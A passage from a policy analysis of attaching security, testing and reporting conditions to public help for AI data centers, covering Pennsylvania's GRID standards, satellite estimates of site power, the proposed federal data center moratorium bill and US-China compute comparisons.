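In exchange for conditions, a government offers developers something they can't easily buy, usually time. The Institute for Progress calculated that a year's electricity for an H100 chip costs about 5 percent of a year's share of the capital cost of installing it, so halving the price of power would save a developer very little. A delay costs far more. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts servers and networking at $26 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. Spread over a four-year working life, that is about $540 million a month. A developer with a gigawatt of chips and no power to run them loses roughly that much value each month, so a government that can shorten the wait has a lot to bargain with.

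Next, officials write the conditions into whatever document grants the help, such as a lease, loan agreement or tax certificate. The conditions have to bind the right companies. A lease at Abilene that bound only Crusoe, the builder, would cover the site's physical security but give nobody a right to test OpenAI's models. The Institute for Progress would therefore place security duties on the builders, operators and users of a site.

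Someone then has to check compliance and penalize breaches, and the table shows who could do this for each condition. The entries on security, grid costs and local promises draw on published proposals or existing programs. The groups above have not worked out terms for testing or reporting, so those entries show what existing agencies and laws could supply.

| Condition | Who could check | What a breach could bring |
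|---|---|---|
| Security of the site and model weights | Federal assessors and intelligence-agency test teams | Repayment of federal money, or no further payments |
| Model testing | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Default on the lease, or no land for the next phase |
| Reports of capacity and use | A federal agency, using electricity meters, chip sales and satellite images | Fines, or prosecution for knowingly false statements |
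| Grid costs | The utility and its state regulator | Loss of a deposit, exit fees or disconnection |
| Jobs, water, noise and other local promises | City or county, with a public dashboard | Lawsuits, daily fines or loss of a tax break |

Security conditions are the easiest to specify because standards already exist. The Institute for Progress names several, including the Defense Department's highest cybersecurity certification for contractors and the strictest federal requirements for unclassified cloud services. It concedes that these would not stop the most capable state hackers. It also wants the National Security Agency and other agencies to attack the sites in tests, screen staff and help track equipment shipments. For enforcement, it points to the CHIPS Act, under which the Commerce Department can demand regular security reports from subsidized chip factories and take money back. *Accelerating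 AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, adds a case for reporting security incidents to governments. Officials could then warn other companies, and the risk of embarrassment would encourage better protection.

Testing is harder to enforce because officials would know at once if a company refused to hand over a model, but not if it trained a second model without telling them. A testing condition therefore depends on accurate reports of what a site is used for. Federal officials now test some models under voluntary agreements, which a company can leave without losing its site.

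Some data centers already face penalties for reserving electricity they don't use. Brookings cites an Ohio rule that makes large new data centers pay for at least 85 percent of the electricity they sign up for, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. A site that reserved 500 megawatts and used 100 would pay for 425. Brookings' *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* explains why voluntary promises, including a White House pledge, are a poor substitute for such rules. It cites an estimate by Sightline Climate, a market research firm, that up to half of the large data centers announced for 2026 might never be built, which could leave other customers paying for unused power plants.

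Some kinds of help give officials more leverage than others. A company gets most of the benefit of a permit on the day an agency issues it, and the December permitting act makes permits harder to cancel. Ending a lease would shut a site worth tens of billions of dollars, so a company might doubt that officials would do it. Officials can more easily suspend and restore a yearly tax exemption, a loan paid in installments or interruptible grid service.

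Fines have to be large to matter. Brookings mentions a proposal for fines of up to $50,000 a day for willful violations of local agreements. A company might simply pay, because a year of fines at the maximum rate would total about $18 million, or 0.06 percent of the roughly $30 billion that Epoch AI estimates a one-gigawatt site costs.

### Pennsylvania's experiment

In May 2026 Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro published standards, known as GRID, for data centers that want state support. Developers had to pay for all their own energy needs, meet environmental requirements and create local jobs. The state's permitting office and Department of Revenue would certify projects that complied, making them eligible for a fast-track permitting program, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania.

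Critics had already asked who would judge compliance. In March, before the full standards came out, Rob Routh of the Natural Resources Defense Council told Spotlight PA (2026) that developers could "technically be consistent" with the principles and still fall short. He cited the demand that data centers bring or pay for new power. Several developers had instead agreed to buy electricity from existing plants, which does not by itself add to supply.

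Shapiro's 18 August order removed every data center from the fast track, including those that met the standards, and applied its main permitting rules to sites with peak demand above 25 megawatts, according to Power Magazine's *Shapiro Sets Binding GRID Requirements in Pennsylvania, Targets Data Center Power Costs* (2026). The state's sales-tax exemption now depends on following the standards. Developers must also prove they have local approval before getting state permits, and agencies under the governor can't sign secrecy agreements about data centers, as Spotlight PA (2026) explained.

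The state House has passed a bill that would put the standards into law and require certified projects to prove compliance through annual reports and verification, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania. Shapiro's experience shows that a state can quickly attach enforceable terms to its help. Developers also have reason to be cautious, because the state withdrew one of its main offers within about three months.

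### Why large American sites are easier to oversee

Supporters can argue that conditions on construction would be useful for overseeing AI because the buildout is concentrating compute in very large sites. The conditions would be of little use if developers could train advanced models anywhere. The five largest data centers that Epoch AI tracks can supply a combined 4.4 gigawatts to computing equipment, 28 percent of the total for all 99 sites in its database. Anthropic expected the leading American developers to need 20 to 25 gigawatts for training by 2028, with about five gigawatts for each of the largest runs. That would mean four or five sites if each company trained in one place.

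The trend fits that forecast fairly well. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record is now about 1.25 gigawatts, so two more doublings would bring it to five gigawatts around August 2028.

Utilities already meter these sites, and their readings can sometimes rule out a large training run. A cluster of Blackwell chips drawing 10 megawatts could perform at most about 3 × 10^25 operations in a month at 16-bit precision, so its electricity bill would show that nobody had completed a 10^26-operation run there that month. A 100-megawatt reading would reveal much less, because the site could be used either to train a model or to answer users' questions. Inspectors would need to see records of the work, which they could compare with the meter readings and the number of chips in the building.

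The US can also enforce its laws more easily at a domestic site. Congress can require the owner to report or admit inspectors, and a court can order the owner to hand over records. For a cluster abroad, Washington would depend on the host government or on US controls on chip exports. The Institute for Progress adds that American intelligence agencies can protect a domestic site better. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* warns that a shortage of power at home could drive developers overseas and expose their technology to foreign adversaries.

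This argument has limits. The Institute for Progress expects five-gigawatt clusters to span several data centers, so inspectors might have to follow one training run across many buildings. Companies also spread the computers that serve users over smaller sites near their customers, and Anthropic reports that many experts expect serving users to take at least as much compute as training. Locating clusters in the United States only gives the government the power to impose duties on their owners, and since January 2025 the government has not required owners to report large clusters.

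### Tracking data centers by satellite

Outsiders can already learn a lot without any reporting rule. Epoch AI started its public database in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15 percent of the AI compute chip makers had delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By 3 December 2026, the database covered an estimated 46 percent of AI compute in operation, though the true figure could be from 30 to 79 percent.

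Epoch AI's researchers find sites through news reports, company statements, permits and satellite images. When they read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognized buildings that resembled Amazon's in Indiana. They look for rows of backup generators, an electrical substation and large cooling units outside the buildings.

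The cooling units are the most useful clue, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Researchers estimate how much heat each unit can remove from its type, its size and the number and width of its fans. They then calculate:

Power for computing equipment = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for other heat, such as from lights and power supplies

Researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google building in Omaha and estimated their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the towers' water flow, which converts to about 212 megawatts. To estimate compute from power, the researchers work out which chips the owner probably had when the building opened, then divide the power by what each chip and its share of the servers use.

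Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time, so a site it puts at 100 megawatts would usually be between 71 and 140. That is too imprecise to decide whether a small site has crossed a legal threshold, but good enough for a site like Abilene, which is far above the old federal reporting threshold. The researchers also check their estimates against other evidence. At Abilene, six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and the researchers settled on 147.

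The method can also be badly wrong. The researchers once mistook the cooling equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for a different type and got an implausible estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for one building. The model can't yet handle standard Amazon buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside. Many sites below 100 megawatts probably go undetected.

Satellite images also don't show who is using the chips or for what, and rental deals between AI companies and hyperscalers are often secret. A modest disclosure requirement could fill part of this gap. Tech Policy Press' *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* lists terms that local governments could set, including disclosure of every company involved in a project and of an identified end user. If towns required this, outsiders could combine a satellite estimate of a site's size with the name of the company training there.

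### Avoidance, repeal and delay

The most serious practical objection is that developers can avoid the conditions by declining the help. Land is rarely an obstacle. *Fast and Permitted*, from the energy data firm Enverus, estimates that private land has room for 117 gigawatts of capacity, more than twice what Anthropic thought AI would need by 2028. This is a particular problem for the Institute for Progress, whose plan works only if companies that accept strict security don't fall behind rivals. A rival that built privately could avoid the expense of that security.

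Private power is harder to arrange than private land. Anthropic doubted that anyone could build five gigawatts of generation beside a data center by 2028, since even the largest American nuclear plants reach only about 4.5. Smaller sites can generate much of their own power, as Abilene does with its gas plant, but according to Epoch AI, sites that start on private power almost always connect to the grid eventually. A grid connection is therefore the help developers find hardest to refuse. However, FERC's job is to keep rates fair and the grid reliable, and it would probably need a new law to require customers to have their AI models tested.

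The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, proposes broader conditions in *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI*. It wants Congress to attach enforceable conditions to all existing federal funding, tax exemptions and financial support for data centers. These would cover many private sites, because a company can receive a tax break wherever it builds. The institute also wants data centers on federal land to be publicly owned and used for public research, so a private company could not get such land by promising better security.

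Conditions set by executive order can also be repealed. Trump ended Biden's land order before any developer had signed a lease under it. If companies had signed, the terms would have been in contracts that outlast an order, although a later administration could still have waived or declined to enforce them. A statute is safer, and the Institute for Progress' reliance on executive action was a weakness of its plan. The CHIPS Act shows that Congress can write conditions into a subsidy. Developers also have a reason to prefer a statute, because it would protect the benefits they were promised.

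Skeptics of local deals doubt that communities can bargain well enough to get useful conditions. Brookings has found that rural negotiations with developers are often lopsided and that local leaders lack good benchmarks for judging an offer. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, granted a project a 70 percent tax exemption for 20 years on condition that it create at least 31 full-time jobs. Greg LeRoy, who directs a group that monitors business subsidies, titled his article on such projects *‘Community Benefits’ from a Hyperscale Data Center are a Mighty Tall Order* (LeRoy, 2026). State standards like Pennsylvania's partly address the problem, because a town doesn't have to invent its own terms or negotiate them alone.

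Supporters of rapid construction object that conditions slow projects down. Whether they do depends largely on when a developer has to meet them. Anthropic estimates that a frontier data center takes 18 to 24 months to build. Assessors could review the center's security plans and screen its staff during those months, and model tests can wait until a model exists. But a requirement to secure new clean power or get local approval before starting work can delay the whole project.

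Supporters of conditions disagree about local approval. Anthropic favors federal land partly because a developer there can avoid state and local zoning, and the Institute for Progress suggests that the Defense Production Act might let the federal government override such rules elsewhere. Brookings and Climate Power, however, want residents to have more influence. A developer could satisfy both groups if residents are willing to negotiate, but if they want no data center at all, as in Chandler, officials have to choose between building quickly and respecting the local decision.

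## The case for halting construction until safeguards exist

Some lawmakers and campaigners want to halt data center construction nationwide until Congress passes stronger laws. Supporters of conditions would bargain with developers while construction continues, but a halt would require safeguards to be in place before construction resumes. It would also apply to private land, so developers couldn't avoid it by declining federal help.

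The environmental group Food & Water Watch called for a national moratorium on new data centers in October 2025 and was probably the first national organization to do so. By 8 December more than 230 groups had joined the call, according to the group's *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025). Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, endorsed the idea on 16 December, as Davidson (2025) reported in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*. A second letter to Congress, in June 2026, had more than 520 signers, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, according to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

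### Why supporters want a halt

Sanders worries most about AI itself. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, presented their moratorium bill as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity" (Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Sanders said leading scientists had told him that AI could soon surpass human intelligence and operate "beyond our control" (Sanders's office, *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*). He also fears that AI will take people's jobs and leave children isolated. Stopping construction is meant to slow the technology until government can regulate it.

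Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, wanted data center construction to stop until lawmakers had a way to protect the environment and household bills. In House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Pallone Calls for National AI Data Center Moratorium at Energy Subcommittee Markup* (2026), he began with electricity bills, citing an estimate by the mid-Atlantic grid operator that its ratepayers paid more than $9 billion in 2025 for the electricity data centers need. He noted that electricity prices had risen 18 percent since Trump's inauguration, though data centers are only one of several causes. He also objected to diesel fumes, noise, and sites that officials approve without studying their water use, but he did not mention dangerous models in that statement.

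Other supporters want residents to decide what gets built near them. Pallone named four towns in his district that had sought their own moratoriums. But a town's moratorium applies only within its borders. The AI Now Institute points to a data center project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line into Mississippi, where it still affected the same people's air and water. The institute therefore wants a national halt, during which states and towns could write their own rules, and a guarantee that federal law wouldn't override stricter local ones. But a national halt would also block data centers in towns that want them.

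These concerns call for different safeguards. A law that made data centers pay for their own power lines would address much of the complaint about electricity bills, and better cooling systems could save water, but neither would make an advanced model safer.

### AI Now's objection to public subsidy

The AI Now Institute objects mainly to who profits from the buildout and who bears the risk. It argues that the federal government has already begun to bail out the AI industry by investing in AI companies, cutting their taxes, brokering their sales abroad and rushing AI into government offices. It also cites a $1 billion federal loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which would power Microsoft's data centers.

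One tax break it wants Congress to repeal is 100 percent bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the whole cost of equipment in the year of purchase. A company that buys $20 billion of servers can cut that year's tax bill by up to $4.2 billion at the 21 percent corporate rate. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years would save it $840 million a year. The total is the same, so the benefit is having the money sooner, much like an interest-free loan from the Treasury.

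AI Now Institute uses the word "bailout" loosely. It defines a bailout as support that prevents a company or industry from collapsing, but most of its examples are of support that helps healthy companies expand. The word fits better for the loan guarantees OpenAI requested in 2025, which would have paid out when a company failed. The institute wants Congress to make clear in advance that it won't rescue AI firms that fail. If investors believed this, they might lend more carefully.

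Free-market critics of subsidies could accept much of this, but AI Now would also use antitrust law and new rules to break up the industry. It suggests barring cloud companies from the market for general-purpose AI models and barring chip designers from investing in AI developers. It also wants regulators to examine "circular" deals, such as a chip supplier investing in a customer that then buys its chips.

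### What the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would do

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on 24 June.

The bill covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a term it leaves undefined. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts that either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to one server rack or cools its hardware with liquid. A rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips draws at least 120 kilowatts, so a 21-megawatt building full of them would qualify. A building of that size with dense racks for scientific computing would qualify too, even if nobody ran AI there. Connected sites under common ownership count as one, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by dividing a campus into 19-megawatt pieces.

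From the day the bill became law, the construction or upgrading of AI data centers "may not commence or proceed", so work would have to stop at OpenAI's half-built sites in Texas, Wisconsin and Michigan. The bill has no exception for projects with permits or for military and intelligence sites, so it would also halt the secure government clusters that OpenAI has asked Congress to provide. The bill sets no fines, but the Energy Secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance.

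The ban has no end date. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws that expressly ended it and ensured that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, to make sure they are safe and effective and don't threaten workers, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity"
- workers share in the gains from AI, including through policies that prevent job losses and spread the companies' wealth
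- new data centers don't raise consumers' utility bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment
- affected communities can approve or reject each data center
- new data centers receive no government subsidy and create union jobs

The approval requirement is a form of licensing and goes much further than Biden's reporting requirements did. But it applies only when a company releases a product, so a developer could still train a powerful model and use it internally without permission. Someone could steal the model, or the developer could lose control of it, before any release.

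Some of the tests would be very hard to pass if a court read them literally, since almost any large building does some environmental harm. In practice, Congress would decide when the safeguards were good enough. A later Congress could also repeal the ban, so the list is more a statement of what the sponsors want than a legal barrier.

Until then, the Energy Secretary would publish quarterly reports on every AI data center, covering its finances, energy, water, emissions, noise, cooling chemicals, wages and jobs. The required topics do not include the number of chips, their computing power, the training runs at the site or how model weights are protected. Each report would also have to certify that the site had used no subsidies, which many existing data centers couldn't truthfully do.

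The bill would also require the Commerce Department to prohibit exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. The United States has no such laws, and probably no other country has all of them, so the clause would begin as a nearly worldwide export ban. How well it worked would depend partly on Commerce's power over American-designed chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships directly to other countries.

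### Who supports a federal moratorium

Sanders introduced the Senate bill alone, and LegisLetter's *S. 4214* (2026), last updated in April, showed no cosponsors. The House bill began with ten sponsors, according to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). By the end of August it had 15, all Democrats, as LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) records:

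- **Northeast and Maryland:** Ocasio-Cortez and Daniel Goldman (New York), James McGovern (Massachusetts), Bonnie Watson Coleman and LaMonica McIver (New Jersey), Kweisi Mfume (Maryland)
- **South:** Terri Sewell and Shomari Figures (Alabama), Steve Cohen (Tennessee)
- **Midwest:** Rashida Tlaib (Michigan), Jesús García (Illinois), André Carson (Indiana)
- **West:** Maxine Waters and Mark DeSaulnier (California), Adelita Grijalva (Arizona)

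Pallone endorsed a federal moratorium on the day Ocasio-Cortez introduced her bill, but did not sponsor it. He soon softened his position, saying only that "we may need a moratorium" if Congress didn't pass adequate protections, according to House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Pallone Opening Remarks at Full Committee Markup* (2026), from a committee meeting on 20 July. Siegel (2026) reported in *Pallone plots data center crackdown* that Pallone would first pursue pollution rules, siting standards and protection for ratepayers. He compared this approach with New York's, which had just become the first state to pause new data center permits while it considered rules. His staff had also been asking Google, Anthropic, Meta and other companies about their energy use and dealings with local communities.

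His preference matters because Democrats won the House in November, which puts him in line to chair the committee that received H.R. 9442. Other senior Democrats are more reluctant. Kathy Castor of Florida, the top Democrat on the energy subcommittee, told Siegel that Congress can't say "We're going to just stop everything now". Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told union leaders in July that his caucus had not said "Don't build data centers". House leader Hakeem Jeffries also avoided endorsing a moratorium. Siegel and Portuondo (2026), in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, called the idea "radioactive".

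Supporters renewed their push for the bill after the elections. On 17 November, McGovern and Chellie Pingree of Maine called for its passage alongside two newly elected Democrats, Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup of new data centers* (2026) reports that Food & Water Watch hosted the event. McGovern is the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which controls how bills reach the House floor, and Pingree is in line to lead the panel that funds the Interior Department, so both will have more influence in January than they had when the bill was introduced.

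The bill still needs a Republican president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Patteson and Merino (2026) reported in *Daily on Energy* that Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the Republican who chairs Energy and Commerce, remained firmly opposed the day after the event. Both versions of the bill will also expire when this Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

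### Why a construction ban is not a compute cap

A construction ban limits the number of data centers, whereas a compute cap limits the calculation itself. The two can diverge quickly, because a site's computing power depends on both its electricity supply and its chips:

Operations per second = power in watts × operations per second per watt

A ban on new sites holds the available power roughly constant, but chips keep improving. Epoch AI has estimated that leading AI chips do about 40 percent more calculation per watt each year, so their efficiency doubles about every two years.

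An existing one-gigawatt site full of Blackwell chips has a theoretical maximum of about 1.25 × 10^21 operations per second. The table shows what the site's maximum would be under a law that prohibits new buildings and extra power but lets the owner change the chips. In the first case, the owner replaces every chip each year. In the second, the owner keeps each chip for four years and so replaces a quarter of them each year.

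| Years after the ban | All chips replaced every year | A quarter replaced every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 × 10^21 | 1.25 × 10^21 |
| 1 | 1.75 × 10^21 | 1.4 × 10^21 |
| 2 | 2.45 × 10^21 | 1.7 × 10^21 |
| 3 | 3.4 × 10^21 | 2.2 × 10^21 |
| 4 | 4.8 × 10^21 | 3.1 × 10^21 |

Few owners would discard year-old chips, so the slower schedule is more realistic. Even on that schedule, the site would have about 2.5 times its original computing power after four years. At 40 percent use, it could complete 10^26 operations, the old federal threshold for reporting a model, in about 22 hours instead of 55. Some older buildings would gain less because they lack the cooling for dense new racks.

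A ban would still slow the industry considerably. If the largest site's electrical power kept doubling every ten months for two years while chips improved by 40 percent a year, its computing power would grow about tenfold, compared with only a doubling if its electrical power were frozen.

A cap would affect the same building differently. If the law fixed its maximum at 1.25 × 10^21 operations per second, an owner who installed 40 percent more efficient chips would reach that maximum at about 714 megawatts. The site's computing power would stay the same and its electricity use would fall.

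A construction ban also does not limit any particular training run. A company could run its chips for twice as long, or train a model on chips it had been using to answer users' questions. If half its compute had been serving users, it could double its training capacity without buying more chips.

S. 4214 is stricter than a construction ban because it also prohibits "upgrading" existing sites. *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026), from Troutman, a law firm that advises on such projects, also describes the bill as a halt to building and upgrading. The bill doesn't define "upgrading." Its definition of a data center includes server racks, so replacing old racks with better ones probably counts. Replacing a broken chip with a newer model might count as maintenance instead.

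If officials enforced a strict reading of the bill, it would come close to capping American compute at its present level. But they would have trouble doing so from the quarterly reports alone. An owner could install much faster chips without using more electricity or water, and only an inspection or a subpoena would reveal the change.

### Objections and replies

Supporters of the buildout object that China would keep building while America stopped. How much that matters depends on China's access to chips and power. The bill's findings cite the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind as favoring a slowdown or pause, but both men made their support conditional on other countries joining. The moratorium, however, would start immediately regardless of what China did, and the bill does not provide for negotiations.

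A halt might also lead companies to build in Canada or the Persian Gulf instead. The sponsors' export clause is meant to prevent this by denying American hardware to those sites unless their governments adopt similar laws. The clause would work better than a domestic ban alone, but it would hurt allies as well as rivals. It also wouldn't affect chips already abroad, and it would encourage other countries to develop their own.

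A halt would hurt construction workers first. The UA, the plumbers' and pipefitters' union and a founder of the American Infrastructure Alliance, said Pallone had "blindsided allies and opponents alike". UA's *Rep. Pallone Pushes Data Center Moratorium; GP McManus Responds* (2026) says the union's president, Mark McManus, will keep fighting to protect data center work. A few days earlier, André Carson, the Indiana cosponsor, had said that data centers could create good union jobs but could also eliminate jobs, according to his office's *Carson Introduces Data Center Moratorium Bill* (2026). The bill would require union labor once building resumed, but that wouldn't help pipefitters who are out of work in the meantime, and most of the jobs AI might eliminate belong to other workers.

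The Data Center Coalition said a moratorium would "limit internet capacity" and slow critical services, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. This objection has some merit because the 20-megawatt test could cover buildings that have little to do with AI.

The ban is also poorly targeted as a safety measure. It treats a data center that runs customer-service chatbots the same as one that trains the most advanced models, and it leaves every existing cluster running. It might also strengthen the largest companies. If nobody could build new data centers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would own most of the scarce computing capacity, and startups would have to rent it at whatever price those companies set. This would be awkward for supporters who object to corporate power, although the antitrust measures AI Now proposes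 could limit the effect.

The sponsors can reply that a precise rule is useless if Congress never passes it. Companies can now build while they lobby against approval of AI products and protection for ratepayers. Under a moratorium, they would have a strong reason to accept both so that they could resume building. Pallone used the threat of a halt this way when he proposed protections first and a moratorium if they failed.

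### Whether AI-safety advocates should join local opponents

The bill already combines fear of advanced AI with local anger about data centers. Its findings quote AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out", and its conditions cover electricity bills and union wages. But the two best-known appeals it cites from AI-safety advocates asked for limits on AI development that could take effect without halting data center construction. The 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* sought a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A later statement, supported by Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

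The argument for an alliance is mainly about political strength. Few voters follow debates about training runs, but many will attend a council meeting about a data center next door. The more than 520 organizations on Food & Water Watch's list give safety advocates access to a larger movement than they have built themselves. Advocates who join early can also influence the movement's demands. Without Sanders's interest in AI risk, a moratorium bill might have aimed only for cheaper electricity and cleaner air, without requiring federal approval of AI products. Even an imperfect halt would give researchers and regulators more time.

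However, many local opponents would be satisfied by concessions that do nothing for AI safety. In June, Pallone's condition for ending a moratorium was that air, water and power bills be protected. OpenAI has promised to pay for its electricity and grid upgrades. If companies kept such promises, much of the opposition might fade just as safety advocates needed it for a harder fight over model testing or licensing.

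The alliance could also drive away advocates' other allies. Every House sponsor of the bill is a Democrat, and *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, urged the party to use the issue to win the midterms. That association might hurt a safety law that needs Trump's signature or lasting support in both parties. Advocates could also damage their reputation for accuracy if they repeated claims about water or prices that they didn't believe.

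AI-safety writers also worry that pauses in general could cause an "overhang". If companies can't use more compute for several years while chips and algorithms improve, progress could jump when the restriction ends. A construction ban carries less of this risk than a pause in training, because large data centers take so long to build that regulators would see new sites before they opened. The risk would be greater if developers used the ban to buy land, order turbines and secure grid connections, none of which the bill prohibits.

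## Whether limits on US compute would hand the lead to China

Opponents of rules much milder than a moratorium also object that China would keep building while America stopped. The strength of this objection depends on how far ahead the United States is, what each country is short of, where restricted compute would go, and how much compute the rule would take away, which differs enormously among a cap, a license requirement and a reporting rule.

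### The size of the lead

The newest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is that 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The estimate uses customs records and domestic production data, so it includes the chips that China makes itself.

An older Epoch AI count, for May 2025, added up the performance of known computing clusters and put the US share at about 75 percent and China's at 15 percent. Researchers can confirm fewer clusters in China, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat such figures for China as a minimum. The newer estimate of 10 percent used a different method, so the drop from 15 percent doesn't prove that China's share fell.

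Other analysts get similar or larger ratios. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at nine to one. Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, forecasts the 2027 gap under two sets of export rules in *Recursive Self-Denial*.

| Estimate | US to China | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | 5 to 1 | Performance of known clusters in each country |
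| Epoch AI, October 2026 | 7 to 1 | Compute that has ended up in each country since 2022 |
| Parrack, October 2026 | 9 to 1 | AI compute overall |
| Rhodium Group, forecast for 2027 | 7 to 1 with looser export controls, 12 to 1 with strict ones | Compute in the US and all compute available to Chinese firms |

Smuggling is a large source of error in estimates of China's compute. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip) into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of around two million. If the true number were 1.6 million, China's total would be nearly 50% larger, and a seven-to-one US lead would shrink to about five to one.

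Renting complicates the count further. A Chinese developer can train a model in Malaysia on chips owned by a Singaporean company, and a count by location would credit that compute to Malaysia. Epoch AI notes that the smuggling estimate doesn't cover rented compute either. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) reports that American chips also run Chinese models for other customers. A bigger American share of compute therefore doesn't guarantee a bigger share for American models.

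The US lead over China in models is much smaller than its lead in compute. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang estimates that the US is six to nine months ahead in models and has about seven times as much compute. One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a better model's output and so needs less compute to nearly match it. If seven times the compute gives the US a lead of only six to nine months, losing a little of that compute would probably shorten the lead by weeks, though supporters of the buildout can say that a six-month lead is easy to lose.

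### Power in America, chips in China

According to OpenAI, China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States added 51. These figures are maximums that many of the plants seldom reach. If the new plants in both countries ran at a quarter of their maximum on average, they would supply about 107 gigawatts in China and about 13 in the United States.

Even after that discount, China has plenty of electricity for AI. The computing equipment at all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database of large data centers can draw about 16 gigawatts, and one year's new Chinese plants could supply nearly seven times that much. Most of that electricity goes to factories, homes and other users, but the government could easily give data centers priority. By Wang's figures, China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts since 2020, and the United States has added roughly 200.

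China lacks the chips to turn this electricity into a matching amount of AI compute. Its data centers used about 140 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, and American ones used 184 to 231, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link*. Chinese data centers of all kinds therefore used 61 to 76 percent as much electricity as American ones, but China had perhaps a seventh as much AI compute.

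Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much difference the chips make. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, uses 170 megawatts for its computing equipment and cost $6.4 billion. The comparison with OpenAI's site at Abilene, also on Epoch AI's estimates, is unflattering:

| | Horinger | Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | About 1,000,000 |
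| Power for computing equipment | 170 MW | 824 MW |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | About 480 | About 1,200 |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | About $79,000 | About $31,000 |

Horinger needs about two and a half times as much electricity and money for the same computing power. China can supply the extra electricity, but it would also have to make far more chips.

Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data to AI chips at high speed. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. Multiplying the two puts Huawei's output at about 1 percent of Nvidia's. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, its output would reach only about 11 percent of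 Nvidia's.

The Institute for Progress reaches a similar figure by a different comparison. It expects the United States to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026 and Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000, according to the Hudson Institute. The Institute for Progress favors a faster American buildout, so it has no obvious reason to understate the Chinese threat.

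Chinese developers also have less money and worse software. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, according to Brookings. The software for Chinese chips has more bugs and poorer documentation than Nvidia's software, and Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

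Forecasts beyond 2028 are much less certain. With strict American controls, Rhodium Group estimates that the gap in 2030 would be 17 to one if Chinese chip production grows slowly and five to one if it grows fast. This uncertainty matters because an American law written in 2027 could still be in force in 2030.

### Where restricted compute would go

Washington has never limited domestic compute, so there is no direct evidence of what would happen if it did. Long waits for power haven't driven the largest sites abroad, but a company that expects to get power eventually has more reason to stay than one facing a legal ban.

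If Congress capped the chips that companies could install in the United States, TSMC would keep making them and Nvidia would look for other buyers. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 gigawatts of large planned projects outside the United States, Europe and China where those chips could go. Some of those projects may never open, and Epoch AI says the war in Iran could disrupt investment in AI from the Persian Gulf. Still, a strict American cap would probably push some construction abroad.

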